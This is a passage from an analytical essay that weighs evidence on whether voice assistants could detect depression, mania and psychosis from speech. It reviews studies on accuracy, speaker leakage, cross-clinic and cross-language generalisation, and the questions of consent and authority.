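An Australian project combined medical care with user choice. UNSW's *Smartphone data could help monitor bipolar disorder* (2017) describes an app, soon to be trialled with the charity SANE Australia, that would monitor a person's phone use for the first signs of mania. It would report a change to two people the user had nominated, usually a doctor and a relative. The app did not analyse the voice, but a voice assistant could use the same arrangement, and OpenAI has built a related feature, Trusted Contact, into ChatGPT.

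The Michigan app suggests a compromise in which software listens for signs of illness on terms the user sets. A person with bipolar disorder could turn on such an app while well and have it alert only them. Clinicians might object that a warning without follow-up does little good, and a person already in mania would probably ignore it. But nobody would be sent to the user's home, and if the software ran entirely on the phone, the company would have no data to sell.

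Opponents of all inference could accept an assistant that responds only to what people say outright. When Alexa answers talk of suicide with a helpline number, it responds to the user's words without inferring anything from their tone. Supporters of the other positions would probably want assistants to do at least this much.

Only people who want assistants to notice and respond to a user's mental state could defend a speaker that comes with detection switched on, sits in a shared home, and reports what it detects to its manufacturer. Even some of them would not defend it.

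### The questions on which they part

Accuracy matters most to people who want assistants to speak up unprompted. A detector that works on 20 seconds of conversation with a nurse may fail on a request to set a timer, which would leave the assistant with no reliable result to act on. Clinicians can use a less accurate tool because they can ask the patient another question. A person with bipolar disorder might need a tool that works only for them, by comparing their speech with their own earlier speech. People who object on grounds of dignity would still object if the detector were more accurate.

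The number of errors grows with the number of users. In Chang's plan, a clinician can correct a false alarm by asking a few questions. If an assistant in millions of homes made mistakes at the same rate, it would flag a great many people who are well, with no clinician to correct it. Whether these false flags would be merely annoying or harmful depends partly on who learns of them and whom they affect. McQuillan expects the mistakes to fall hardest on people who are already disadvantaged.

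Even a perfectly accurate detector could also fail to help anyone. Chang counted screenings and Al Ghoul collected ratings of conversations, but neither measured whether anyone recovered. Those who would keep inference within care believe that most of the benefit comes from the clinician who follows up. If a few words from an assistant helped on their own, the case for keeping detectors out of the home would be much weaker. There would be little reason to collect flags at all if they helped nobody, even in a clinic.

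People who otherwise agree are divided over consent. Letting the user decide works only if a choice made while well still counts when the user is ill. Supporters of this position must also explain how to treat a guest or child in the same room who hasn't chosen anything. Chang's tool avoids these problems by not involving the patient at all, which its opponents consider its worst feature.

The comparison with a friend implies that a company that can tell from speech that someone is ill has a duty not to ignore it. Opponents can reply that a company that never builds a detector has no such information to ignore. That reply is weaker if the company's model registers tone without a dedicated detector.

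Even if everyone agreed on the rest, they would still dispute who has authority, because somebody must set the threshold for a flag and decide when to change it. Chang accepted the FDA as the judge but, after four one-hour meetings in four years, wanted quicker answers from it. Mouchabac and colleagues would leave the choice with each patient and have a committee audit the tools for failures as well as successes. The EDPB and EDPS asked for outside assessors to examine each high-risk system before it went on sale, instead of letting developers certify their own. They wanted data protection authorities, which are independent of both government and industry, to supervise the systems afterwards.

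## How well speech reveals depression

In most published tests, software designed to detect depression from speech does better than chance, but how much better depends on how researchers run the test. *Performance of Automatic Speech Analysis in Detecting Depression* (Maran, Braquehais and colleagues, 2025) pooled 105 studies published since 2013, many of which included several experiments on the same recordings. Reviewers usually take the best result from each study, but this review took both the best and the worst. The best results averaged a sensitivity of 0.84 and a specificity of 0.83, while the worst averaged 0.63 and 0.60. A system at the lower level would miss more than a third of the depressed people it assessed and wrongly flag four in ten of the others.

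The gap comes from choices made within each study. Suppose a team records 100 people and tries four sets of features with five algorithms, which gives it 20 results. The highest result is partly due to a good method and partly due to luck, since some combination will happen to suit those 100 people. Luck therefore also inflates the average when a review takes the highest result from each study. The lowest result understates how well a product would work, because no company would sell the worst combination. A carefully built product should perform somewhere between the two averages, provided that its users resemble the volunteers and speak in similar conditions.

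On average, 46% of the participants in these studies were depressed, a far higher share than among people who own a smart speaker. Maran and colleagues suspect that the software does better with severe depression than with mild, but most of the studies gave too little information about severity to check. The reviewers also judged 50 of the 105 studies to be at high risk of bias in at least one respect, such as how the researchers chose participants or analysed the data.

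### A test with nearly 15,000 volunteers

Many of the studies were small, and one had just 14 participants. A much larger test came from Kintsugi, whose founder urged the FDA's advisers not to wait for a perfect tool. Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, recruited adults in the United States and Canada through Reddit, Craigslist, Facebook and Instagram. Each volunteer received five dollars for filling in a questionnaire and answering "How was your day?" aloud for at least 25 seconds on their own device.

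Of the 85,530 people who enrolled, 64,058 failed the eligibility checks, which screened out incomplete, duplicate and fraudulent entries. Another 6,574, almost a third of those who passed, were trying to make a recording but sent audio the researchers could not use. The researchers trained the model on 10,442 of the remaining 14,898 people and tested it on the other 4,456.

The questionnaire was the PHQ-9, which doctors commonly use to screen for depression. It asks how often in the past two weeks a person has had each of nine problems, such as low mood, poor sleep or little interest in doing things. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so the total runs from 0 to 27. The researchers counted a total of 10 or more as moderate to severe depression. By that cutoff, the voice model had the 71.3% sensitivity and 73.5% specificity that Briganti and Lechien list. It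 missed a larger share of the depressed men than of the depressed women.

These figures leave out the hardest cases. The model scored each recording from 0 to 1, and when the score fell in a middle band, it recommended further evaluation instead of classifying the person. This happened with 920 of the 4,456 people in the test, or about 20%, and the researchers calculated sensitivity and specificity from the other 3,536. If the 920 count as failures, the model was right about only about 58% of the people tested. In a clinic, a doctor could then question the patient, but a voice assistant would have to question the user itself or say nothing.

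Three of the five authors worked for Kintsugi and held shares in it, and the company controlled the data and the decision to submit the paper. This is not a strong reason to doubt the results, because they are modest, but an independent test would be stronger evidence.

Agreeing with a questionnaire is also different from agreeing with a diagnosis. A person can score 10 on the PHQ-9 because of grief, a new baby or a physical illness, and a clinician would ask about these before diagnosing depression. Mazur and colleagues put the questionnaire's sensitivity and specificity at 88%, so a voice model that reproduced its results perfectly would still miss about one depressed person in eight. This problem is common across the field. Of the studies that Maran and colleagues reviewed, 51 used the PHQ-9 or its eight-question version as their standard, and only ten used DSM criteria.

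Kintsugi's volunteers used their own phones and computers wherever they were, which makes this test closer to consumer use than most. But they knew the study was about depression, and they typically talked about their day for nearly a minute, much longer than a command to a smart speaker.

### Tone or words

If the signs of depression lie in the sound of the voice, an assistant might be able to detect them in any utterance, including a request for a song. If they lie in the words, it can detect them only when people talk about their lives, and the company has to process what they say.

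*Scalable depression monitoring with smartphone speech* (Emden, Richter and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly. Once a week, an app asked German-speaking volunteers how they had felt in the past week, and they answered freely for one to three minutes. The researchers collected 3,151 of these voice diaries from 284 people, of whom 128 had a current or past diagnosis of depression. They tried to predict each person's score on the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 63.

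They measured success with R-squared, the share of the variation in people's scores that the predictions account for. Perfect prediction gives 1, predicting the average score for everybody gives 0, and anything less accurate than that gives a negative value.

| What the software used | R-squared |
|---|---|
| Two text embeddings combined | 0.41 |
| Best single text embedding | 0.34 |
| Word counts, weighted towards rarer words | 0.19 |
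| Best audio embedding | 0.06 |
| Timing, pauses and simple word statistics | −0.09 |

Adding audio to the text helped less than adding a second text model. The best combination had an average error of 4.4 points, compared with 6.2 for predicting the average score for everyone. But the best single text model was sometimes off by 12 points, enough to put someone with minimal symptoms in the range for moderate depression.

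When the researchers repeated the analysis with patients only, the best R-squared fell to 0.20. Part of the original success had come from telling patients apart from healthy volunteers, whose scores were much lower on average. Words can show that someone is a patient without showing how they feel now. In the diaries with the highest depression scores, people often mentioned psychiatrists, clinics and changes of medication, which a person may go on mentioning long after starting to recover. For the people who kept the most diaries, Emden and colleagues also tried to detect when an individual was getting worse, as an assistant would need to do to warn someone of a relapse. Detection was close to chance for rises of three or five points on the questionnaire, and only somewhat better for rises of seven.

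The design favoured words over sound, because someone asked how they felt last week can simply say they felt dreadful. It may also have underestimated how much sound reveals, because the audio embeddings came from the final layer of each speech model. *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech* (Pattanayak, Kang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the middle layers captured emotion and intonation better.

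Other comparisons show smaller differences. Across several collections of recordings, *Foundation Model-based Evaluation of Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025) found average scores of 76.6% for models that used speech and 76.7% for models that used text. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, a review of studies that used spoken or written language, reported a pooled accuracy of 0.80, close to the 0.81 that Maran and colleagues found for the best results in their review, where only 15 of the 105 studies looked at vocabulary. But the two reviews cover different people doing different tasks, so they cannot show which kind of evidence would work better for the same speaker.

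Tao, Li and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable recent result for sound in *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior*. They classified 52 Mandarin speakers using acoustic features alone, with an F1 score of up to 89.6%. F1 combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, and 100% is perfect. The software combined a passage read aloud with answers to interview questions. It did better when the questions were about happy or unhappy subjects than when they were neutral, and most of what people say to a voice assistant is neutral.

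Menne, Dörr and colleagues (2026), in *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression*, tested which acoustic signs of depression are consistent across locations. At clinics in Aachen and Oldenburg, Germany, 64 patients with depression and 71 healthy people each told one happy and one unhappy story from their lives. Several of the researchers work for ki:elements, whose software analysed the recordings. The paper reports that pauses were among the most robust signs. In the unhappy story, the patients paused for 47 seconds in total and the healthy people for 17.

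However, the patients also told much longer stories, averaging 81 seconds compared with 31 for the healthy volunteers. Going by these averages, silence took up about 58% of the patients' recordings and 56% of the volunteers', so most of the difference in pausing reflects how long people talked. The patients' longer stories also conflict with the textbook picture, in which depressed people say less. An assistant could not rely on a sign like this, because a request to set a timer is short whatever the user's mood.

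Jitter and shimmer, which measure roughness in the voice, did worse. In recordings of the unhappy story, both were higher in patients than in healthy people at Aachen, but lower in patients at Oldenburg. An illness should not affect the vocal folds in opposite ways at two clinics. The clinics used different tablets and did not fix the distance to the speaker's mouth, and Menne and colleagues conclude that the measures reflected the recording conditions. This is a problem for the home system that Länzlinger and colleagues designed, which relies partly on these measures and would record people from anywhere in the room.

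Pitch and loudness have also been less useful than hoped for detecting depression. *The Role of Voice Acoustics in Depression Assessment* (Cantor-Cutiva and Carrillo-González, 2026) combined the six studies that reported usable figures for average pitch. Depressed people spoke 1.82 hertz lower than people without depression, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

A larger analysis, *Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity* (Yeh, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar result for average pitch, pitch range, loudness and word duration. It used 189 interviews from DAIC-WOZ, a public collection in which volunteers talk to an animated interviewer. None of the four measures had a correlation above 0.044 with the speaker's depression score, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The sample was large enough to rule out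 a correlation of even 0.20. The measures described each speaker's usual voice well and were consistent from one half of an interview to the other, so poor measurement is an unlikely explanation for the weak correlations. The researchers did not count pauses, and a model that combines many features could still find a pattern that no single measure shows.

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) found that several general voice models also relied more on words than on sound when recognising emotion. When the words were neutral and only the voice carried the emotion, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced, was right 41.7% of the time, even when given both the recording and a transcript. Depression is probably harder to hear than emotion.

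On balance, when people talk about themselves, their words are better evidence of depression than the sound of their voice. The sound carries some signal, but it is weaker and changes more with the microphone and the task. This makes a detector that works on routine commands less plausible.

### When software recognises the speaker

Some papers nevertheless report accuracies above 90%. One reason is speaker leakage, a testing error in which a model appears to detect illness because it recognises individual speakers.

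Suppose researchers record ten volunteers, five of them depressed, for five minutes each and cut every recording into 100 three-second clips. They shuffle the 1,000 clips, train the software on 800 and test it on the other 200. One of the depressed volunteers, Maria, has a slight lisp and a fridge that hums. About 80 of her clips end up in the training set, all labelled "depressed", and about 20 in the test set. Software that has learned only to connect the lisp and the hum with that label will get all 20 right. If it learns similar cues for the other nine volunteers, it will score 100% without having learned anything about depression, and it can only guess whether an eleventh volunteer is depressed. Researchers can prevent this misleading score by putting all of a person's clips in either the training set or the test set.

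Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, measured the size of the error with the same 189 interviews. They trained each model twice, using equal numbers of clips, and tested it both times on the same 714 clips from 38 people. The first training set contained none of those 38 voices, and the second contained other clips of all of them. One model was right 97.7% of the time when its training included the speakers and 58.7% when it didn't. With new speakers, the best model only matched the score of about 70% that it would get by never flagging anybody, because about 70% of people in the whole collection were not depressed.

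The model that scored 97.7% also identified which of the 38 people was speaking in 91% of the clips, whereas guessing would succeed in fewer than 3%. When the researchers tried to train it to ignore identity, it still identified the speaker in 67% of clips, and its accuracy with new speakers rose only to 62.4%.

Pattanayak and colleagues found the same effect in two languages. When they let clips from the same speaker appear in both the training and test sets, and changed nothing else, F1 rose from 0.48 to 0.75 in English and from 0.63 to 0.86 in Mandarin. They also inspected the public code of an earlier Mandarin study with an F1 near 0.95 and found that it had split the clips without regard to speaker.

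Nobody knows how many published results have this fault. A third of the studies in the review by Maran and colleagues used DAIC-WOZ, and the review groups studies by how they divided their data but does not report whether the same speakers appeared in both the training and test sets. Some of the best results behind the averages of 0.84 and 0.83 are therefore probably too high. The weaker results from the Kintsugi study and from Emden and colleagues deserve more trust because both studies avoided the problem. Each Kintsugi volunteer gave a single recording, and Emden and colleagues kept all of a person's diaries on the same side of the split.

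Leakage could matter more for a personal assistant, even though the assistant is supposed to recognise its owner's voice. In DAIC-WOZ each person has one interview and one label, so a model that recognises the speaker always gives the right answer. But an assistant's owner may be depressed in March and well by August. If the model has learned to associate that person's voice with depression, it will go on flagging them after they recover. It may also miss a person's first episode if it has learned to associate their voice with being well.

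### New clinics and new languages

Even a model that has learned real signs of depression may fail on recordings from another place. In an earlier study at Aachen, Menne and colleagues built a speech model that distinguished patients from healthy volunteers with an AUC of 0.93. For the new study, they trained models on the Aachen recordings and tested them on the 39 people at Oldenburg, who spoke the same language and told the same kinds of story. The AUC was 0.63, and it fell to 0.59 when the researchers adjusted for age and education, which differed between the two groups of patients.

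The speech model flagged 95% of the patients at Oldenburg but also about two-thirds of the healthy people. A model given only each person's age, sex and years of education did slightly better than the speech model, with an AUC of 0.67. The Beck questionnaire alone reached 0.82, and adding speech raised that only to 0.83. With 39 people, all of these figures are rough, and the smaller differences could be chance. Still, the drop from 0.93 is large, and a company's customers would vary much more than the patients of two German university clinics.

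Models can also fail when they are applied to another language. In Mandarin, pitch distinguishes one word from another, so a speaker cannot flatten it as freely as an English speaker can. Pattanayak and colleagues trained simple models on English interviews and tested them on ten Mandarin speakers, five of whom were depressed. The models flagged none of the ten speakers as depressed. A larger speech model did better than a smaller one in English but worse in Mandarin. Both were trained on English speech, so a bigger model will not necessarily work for more people.

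The researchers' own method trains on both languages at once and pushes depressed speakers of each towards similar embeddings. When they tested it on each of 52 Mandarin speakers in turn, it reached an F1 of 0.64. Because 23 of the 52 were depressed, a program that flagged everyone would have scored 0.61.

Tao and colleagues got their much higher score of 89.6% from the same collection of 52 people. They present it as evidence that their method works across languages, since it had done about as well in Italian. But they trained a new model on Mandarin recordings, so a company using their method would have to collect recordings from depressed and healthy speakers of every language it wanted to cover. Tao and colleagues report mixed results for models trained in one language and used in another. Models have transferred fairly well among German, Hungarian and Italian, and slower speech went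 with more severe depression in English, Spanish and Dutch. But one model trained on English was right only 48.72% of the time in Mandarin.

Language may not be the main obstacle. *Speech-Based Depressive Mood Detection in the Presence of Multiple Sclerosis* (2025) compared tests within one language with tests across languages, and included people with multiple sclerosis, a disease of the nervous system. It found the task about equally difficult in each case. This and the Oldenburg result suggest that any change of speakers and surroundings can cause much of the drop in performance, even when the language stays the same.

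### What a study inside an assistant would have to show

Moving to a voice assistant would change the speakers, the surroundings and the task at once. One of the nearest precedents is *Smartphone-Detected Ambient Speech and Self-Reported Measures of Anxiety and Depression* (Di Matteo, Wang and colleagues, 2021), an exploratory study of speech that phones picked up passively as people went about their day. It compared the words in that speech with the participants' own reports of their symptoms.

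A convincing test of whether an assistant can detect depression would need to recruit ordinary users regardless of their mood and, with their consent, study what they already say to the device, without prompting them to describe their day. The researchers would fix the model and its threshold in advance, then test it on people, homes and microphones not used in training. They would have to report how many users said too little for the model to assess, and include those users in the results.

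That number could be large. In a collection of podcasts, Yeh, Mahapatra and colleagues found that 10 to 20 words were enough for a stable measure of a speaker's average pitch or loudness, but 200 were not enough for pitch range. The request to set an alarm for seven, or perhaps nine, had 18 words. An assistant could combine requests over many days, but it would then mix speech from mornings and evenings and, in a shared home, from different people.

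To measure depression itself and not a questionnaire score, a study would need clinicians to interview both flagged and unflagged users soon after the recordings, without seeing the software's results. The clinicians would also have to repeat the interviews over many months, because a system can separate people who tend to be depressed from people who tend not to be, as the voice diaries showed, and still miss when one of them gets worse.

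The researchers should also compare the detector with an assistant that asks users about their symptoms. With the user's knowledge, a voice assistant could read the nine questions of the PHQ-9 aloud in a few minutes, and the answers would predict a clinician's diagnosis better than any speech model has reliably done with strangers. Some people would refuse to answer or would play down their symptoms. A detector would be most useful for these people, so the study would have to report separately how well it worked for them.

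## How well speech reveals mania and psychosis

Mania should be easier to detect from speech than depression. Someone who talks fast, loudly and without a break is easy to notice, and would probably give a voice assistant more speech to analyze. Psychosis can change both how speech sounds and how much sense it makes. Researchers have reported some high scores for detecting both conditions, but as with depression, the scores tend to fall when the software is tested on people whose speech was not in its training data.

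### Two Danish studies of everyday phone calls

Some of the most useful evidence on mania comes from Copenhagen, where Maria Faurholt-Jepsen's research group analysed the ordinary phone calls of people with bipolar disorder. An app on each patient's Android phone took 6,552 acoustic measurements during calls. The researchers received only these measurements, so they did not analyse what anyone said.

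The group's earlier study, *Voice analysis as an objective state marker in bipolar disorder* (2016), followed 28 outpatients for 12 weeks. Every two weeks, a researcher who could not see the phone data interviewed each patient and scored their symptoms. A score of 13 or more on the Young Mania Rating Scale counted as a manic or mixed state, where "mixed" means having symptoms of mania and depression together. The researchers applied that label to the patient's calls from the day of the interview and the three days before. The software separated manic or mixed states from euthymia with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for depression. It caught 97% of the manic or mixed examples but also flagged 48% of the euthymic ones.

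Faurholt-Jepsen, Rohani and colleagues (2021), in *Voice analyses using smartphone-based data in patients with bipolar disorder, unaffected relatives*, followed 121 patients for up to 972 days, although the average participant supplied recordings on only 157 days. The AUC for distinguishing mania from euthymia was 0.66. The software missed 58% of the manic recordings and wrongly flagged a quarter of the euthymic ones as manic.

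| | 2016 study | 2021 study |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with bipolar disorder | 28 | 121, of whom 100 also rated their mood |
| Follow-up | 12 weeks | Up to 972 days |
| Who judged the patient's mood | A researcher, every two weeks | The patient, every day |
| Examples of mania | 21 interviews, including mixed states | 1,205 voice recordings |
| How researchers divided the data for testing | At random | By person, for the general model |
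| General model, trained on many patients | AUC 0.89 | AUC 0.51 |
| Personal model, trained on one patient | Accuracy 61%, in three patients | AUC 0.66 |

The 0.89 came from a general model and the 0.66 from personal ones. The general model in the 2021 study scored 0.51, about what guessing would score, so the drop between general models is from 0.89 to 0.51, which is larger than the headline figures suggest.

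The most likely cause is how the researchers divided their data. The 2016 paper describes a random division and does not mention keeping each patient's calls in the same set, so speaker leakage may partly explain its result. In 2021, the researchers guarded against this leakage. They also ran the analysis on the same recordings without the safeguard and got significantly better results.

The general model's 97% sensitivity to mania in the 2016 study may also be partly due to identical examples appearing in both training and testing. Its accuracy for mania was 74%, about halfway between its sensitivity and its specificity of 52%, which suggests that about half of the test examples were manic. Yet in the interviews, patients were judged to be in a manic or mixed state only 21 times and euthymic 103 times. The researchers had balanced the training data by copying randomly chosen examples of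 the rarer state. If they did this before separating the training and test data, copies of the same example could have ended up in both. The paper mentions balancing only the training set, so this may not be what happened.

The two studies also defined mania differently. The 2021 study counted a patient as manic on any day they rated their mood above 0.5 on a scale from −3 to +3. Some of those were probably good days rather than manic ones, and patients' ratings correlated only weakly (0.39) with clinicians' mania scores. Somebody in a severe episode might also rate their mood as normal or stop entering ratings in the app. But poor labels are unlikely to explain the whole drop. Raising the cutoff to 1 made no difference, and when the researchers counted only days with raised mood, raised activity and less than six hours' sleep, the general model still reached only 0.58.

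The 2021 result is the better guide for judging an assistant, because the patients were talking on their own phones in daily life and the general model was tested on patients whose speech it had not been trained on. But a phone call to a friend gives software far more speech than a request for the weather forecast.

### A known voice and a new one

Suppose Anna speaks five syllables a second when she is well and six when she is manic, while Ben speaks three and a half when well and four and a half when manic. A general model might flag anyone who speaks faster than 4.75 syllables a second, so it would always flag Anna and never flag Ben. A model calibrated to each person's usual speed could flag a rise of one syllable a second instead, which would classify both correctly.

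Mania may also change people's speech in different directions. Zaher and colleagues describe a study by Kaczmarek-Majer and others that followed 51 patients through their phone calls. More severe mania went with louder, faster speech in men, but with quieter, lower and less clear speech in women. A general model that detects mania by the textbook signs of loud, rapid speech could miss many of the women.

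Pan and others found the same advantage for personal models in a smaller study, which recorded 21 inpatients talking to clinicians during a manic episode and after it. *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder* (Kutcher, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best method scored 0.886 within individuals and 0.727 across them, where 1 is perfect. The score across individuals is much higher than the 0.51 in the Danish study, perhaps because mania is easier to recognise in patients ill enough to be in hospital.

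These results suggest that an assistant should not try to infer a new user's mental state. It has no record of how that person normally sounds, and the general model it would have to rely on did no better than chance on everyday calls. The assistant could also learn the wrong baseline if someone buys a smart speaker during a manic spending spree, because it would treat their fast, excited speech as normal.

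The difficulty with a known user is getting examples of their speech during an episode. The Danish personal models learned from days that the patient had labelled as manic, and only 3% of the recordings used to compare mania with euthymia came from those days. In 2016 just three of the 28 patients supplied enough data for a personal model of mania. An assistant would need to record its user during at least one episode, and someone would then have to label the weeks when it happened, so a model of this kind cannot recognise a person's first episode.

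A company could avoid the need for labels by having the assistant learn only what is usual for a user and flag any large departure from it. But a heavy cold, a new partner or a new microphone might also cause one, and the software could not identify the cause.

Even the AUC of 0.66 may overstate how well a personal model works for the user it was trained on. Such a model has to be trained and tested on the same person's calls, and the paper does not describe keeping all the calls from an episode in either the training set or the test set. If calls from one manic week were in both, the test showed only that the software could recognise other calls from that week. A user would want software trained on this year's episode to recognise next year's.

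### Mania research in 2026

Two reviews published in 2026 cover most of this research, and neither found software ready for use. Kutcher and colleagues examined 57 studies of passive monitoring in bipolar disorder, nine of which analysed speech. No team that built a predictive model had tested it on an outside dataset. Some recent scores are high, however. Ji and others used software to analyse spoken journals from 93 inpatients, and it detected mania with an AUC of 0.90. But journals kept for a study are very different from everyday requests to a voice assistant.

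Zaher and colleagues reviewed 43 studies and concluded that speech markers are not ready for predicting relapse or making diagnoses. They think the markers could sooner help clinicians compare repeated recordings of the same patient. The studies tested whether software could recognise a state the patient was already in, and none predicted a coming change of mood. A patient already in such a state may no longer accept a warning.

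Both reviews also show that an early high score can remain influential after a weaker follow-up. Zaher and colleagues give 0.89 as the top of the range for detecting mood states, and Kutcher and colleagues describe the software behind it as highly effective. Zaher and colleagues rate the quality of the 2016 study at 100% and the 2021 study at 90%. Their five criteria include diagnosis and the choice of control group, but not whether researchers tested the software on new people. A company advertising a mania detector could cite the 0.89 from a respectable review.

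The voice may not be the best signal for mania. Kutcher and colleagues describe a study in which Lim and others used wristband sleep data to predict the next day's mood episodes in 111 patients and reported an AUC of 0.98 for mania. Ortiz and others found that changes in sleep variability came a median of three days before a hypomanic episode. These models also need testing on outside data, but they were at least used to forecast episodes.

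An assistant doesn't measure sleep, but it does record when people talk to it. If a user who normally stops using it at eleven at night has asked for music at four in the morning all week, the timestamps may be a better clue to their mental state than the sound of the requests. A rule that restricted only voice analysis would leave those timestamps available to the company.

### The sound of psychosis

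Researchers have looked for both acoustic and linguistic signs of psychosis. *Speech analysis and speech emotion recognition in mental disease*, a review of 12 studies, describes a comparison of 45 patients with schizophrenia and 35 healthy people. The patients varied their pitch less, paused more and spoke more quietly.

*Acoustic speech markers for schizophrenia-spectrum disorders* (de Boer, Voppel and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known large test, which took place in Utrecht, the Netherlands. The researchers interviewed 142 patients and 142 healthy people of similar age and sex. The interviews averaged 11 minutes and kept to neutral topics, so that patients would not reveal their illness by talking about it. Software reduced each person's speech to 88 acoustic measurements. The researchers trained a model on everyone except ten people, tested it on those ten, and repeated the process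 until they had tested everybody.

The model classified 86.2% of participants correctly, with a sensitivity of 85.1% and a specificity of 87.2%. Patients spoke in shorter fragments with longer pauses, and their voices were tenser and apparently more monotonous. Each person contributed a single set of measurements, so the result could not be inflated by having the same speaker in both the training and test data.

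The recording conditions were much better than in any home. Each participant wore a microphone two centimetres from the mouth, because distance considerably affects recorded loudness, and the interviewer was recorded on a separate channel so that software could remove their voice. Variation in loudness was among the ten most useful measurements, but in a kitchen, recorded loudness also varies as a person moves around.

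Melshin, DiMaggio and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a look at your speech*, used much shorter samples. They cut recordings of 227 patients and 92 healthy people in Canada into ten-second pieces, turned each piece into a picture of its sound frequencies over time, and used a neural network to classify the pictures. For people whose recordings were not used in training, the network classified 87.8% of the pieces correctly, with an AUC of about 0.86. However, the researchers kept only uninterrupted ten-second stretches and discarded short answers, a rule that would exclude almost everything people say to a smart speaker.

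Neither result shows that psychosis changes the voice in a distinctive way. *Acoustic Patterns in Schizophrenia* (Parola, Simonsen and colleagues, 2018) reports that clinicians who rate patients by ear find severe changes in many aspects of the voice, whereas acoustic measurements show weaker and less consistent ones. Clinicians may be hearing something the measurements miss, or knowing the diagnosis may influence what they hear.

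*Vocal markers of schizophrenia* (Parola, Rybner and colleagues, 2023) later tested models on more than 4,000 recordings of 231 patients and 238 healthy people who spoke Danish, German, Mandarin or Japanese. Models trained in one language reached an F1 between 70% and 80% on new speakers of that language, but performed close to chance on speakers of a different one. Training on several languages together raised F1 only to between 55% and 60%, which the researchers considered far too low for clinical use.

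Schizophrenia therefore seems unlikely to have a strong acoustic profile that holds across languages. As with depression, a company would need recordings in each language and a way to handle households that switch between two.

### When the words lose their thread

The best-known linguistic sign of psychosis is a loss of coherence. Software designed to detect this loss usually treats speech as coherent when consecutive words or sentences are very similar in meaning.

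Results from Japan suggest that this assumption can fail. *An integrative NLP framework identifies multilevel linguistic phenotypes of schizophrenia across tasks* compared transcripts from 104 patients and 101 healthy people. In free conversation, the patients' words were more alike in meaning than the healthy people's, as if the patients were drawing on a narrower range of ideas. Software might therefore rate a patient who keeps returning to the same few subjects as more coherent than a healthy person who tells a wide-ranging story. A detector that flagged only low similarity would miss the patient and might flag the healthy person.

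Together, the linguistic measures gave an AUC of 0.87, although the uncertainty range was 0.74 to 0.97. Patients also used fewer case particles, the short words that mark a noun's role in a Japanese sentence. English has no direct equivalent, so linguistic signs may not carry over to other languages any better than acoustic ones.

Psychosis and mania share some linguistic signs. Zaher and colleagues associate mania with derailment (slipping from one subject to another), repeated words and grammatical errors. On many measures, people with bipolar disorder fall between healthy people and people with schizophrenia. A system that detects disordered speech might therefore correctly flag a problem but name the wrong condition. Confusing the two matters less if the system only suggests seeing a doctor than if it tells the user or a relative what the illness is.

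### Symptom scores at ten sites

A monitoring system would need to estimate how ill someone is now, whatever their diagnosis. *Predicting PANSS symptoms in schizophrenia spectrum disorders using speech only* (He, Kirdun and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt so far. The study pooled recordings of 453 patients from ten sites in Europe, the Americas and Asia. PANSS, the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, is a set of symptoms that clinicians rate after an interview, each from 1 (absent) to 7 (extreme).

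The researchers chose eight symptoms linked to relapse and tried to predict each symptom's score from audio clips of up to a minute, without a transcript. For the symptoms hardest to predict, the typical error was about 1.5 points, measured as root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large misses.

An error of 1.5 points is large on a seven-point scale. Clinicians commonly treat a score of 3 or below as compatible with remission. A patient whose true score for delusions is 3 could be rated 1.5, close to having none, or 4.5, well above the remission cutoff. For patients with true scores near 3, a relapse alert set at 4 would often raise false alarms or miss relapses.

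An error is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Most of the patients had low scores, so a program that ignored the recordings and gave everyone the average score would often be close. That program's error can be calculated from the R-squared values that He and colleagues report for each symptom.

| Symptom | Typical error of the speech model | Typical error from giving everyone the average | R-squared |
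|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 1.53 | 1.68 | 0.18 |
| Disorganised thinking | 1.11 | 1.34 | 0.32 |
| Hallucinations | 1.54 | 1.66 | 0.14 |
| Blunted affect | 1.03 | 1.21 | 0.28 |
| Social withdrawal | 1.43 | 1.58 | 0.18 |
| Lack of spontaneity in conversation | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| Mannerisms and posturing | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.07 |
| Unusual thought content | 1.28 | 1.62 | 0.38 |

Listening to the patient improved the estimate of delusions by about 0.15 of a point. It helped most with unusual thought content and disorganised thinking, and very little with mannerisms and posturing, which clinicians mostly identify by sight.

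Even these gains may be slightly overstated. He and colleagues tried 16 algorithms with three sets of features and chose the final model for each symptom by its score on the test data, so part of its lead over the others may be luck, as with the best results in depression research. The models also did worse for severely ill patients and tended to underestimate their symptoms, because the training data contained few such people. The researchers argue that this matters less for spotting relapse, since severe symptoms are usually obvious and a warning is useful before they appear. That is reasonable in a clinic, but someone who lives alone may have nobody to notice even severe symptoms.

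The researchers also tested the models on five new patients and considered the results surprisingly good for every symptom except hallucinations. For disorganised thinking, the typical error was only 0.67. The individual scores for delusions are less encouraging. Clinicians had given three of the patients a 5, one a 3 and one, who had no delusions, a 1. The software scored all five between 2.6 and 3.1, with the highest score for the patient who had no delusions. For hallucinations, which clinicians had scored from 3 to 5, every prediction was below 1.4.

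The same five patients returned about three months later. The software's delusion score rose for all of them, while the clinicians' scores stayed the same for four and fell for the other. The change in speaking tasks may explain the rise, since patients mainly described pictures at the second visit but did a full range of tasks at the first. With five people, it could also be chance. Similarly, if a user who normally chatted with an assistant in the evenings began using it only for shopping lists, their score might change even though their health had not.

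### Who will relapse, and when

Dalal, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical psychopathology-based early relapse prediction model using speech and language in psychosis*, tried to predict relapse directly. They recorded 68 people in London, Ontario, who had just come to a clinic with a first episode of psychosis. Each person spent three minutes describing pictures. Over the following year, 12 relapsed and went into hospital.

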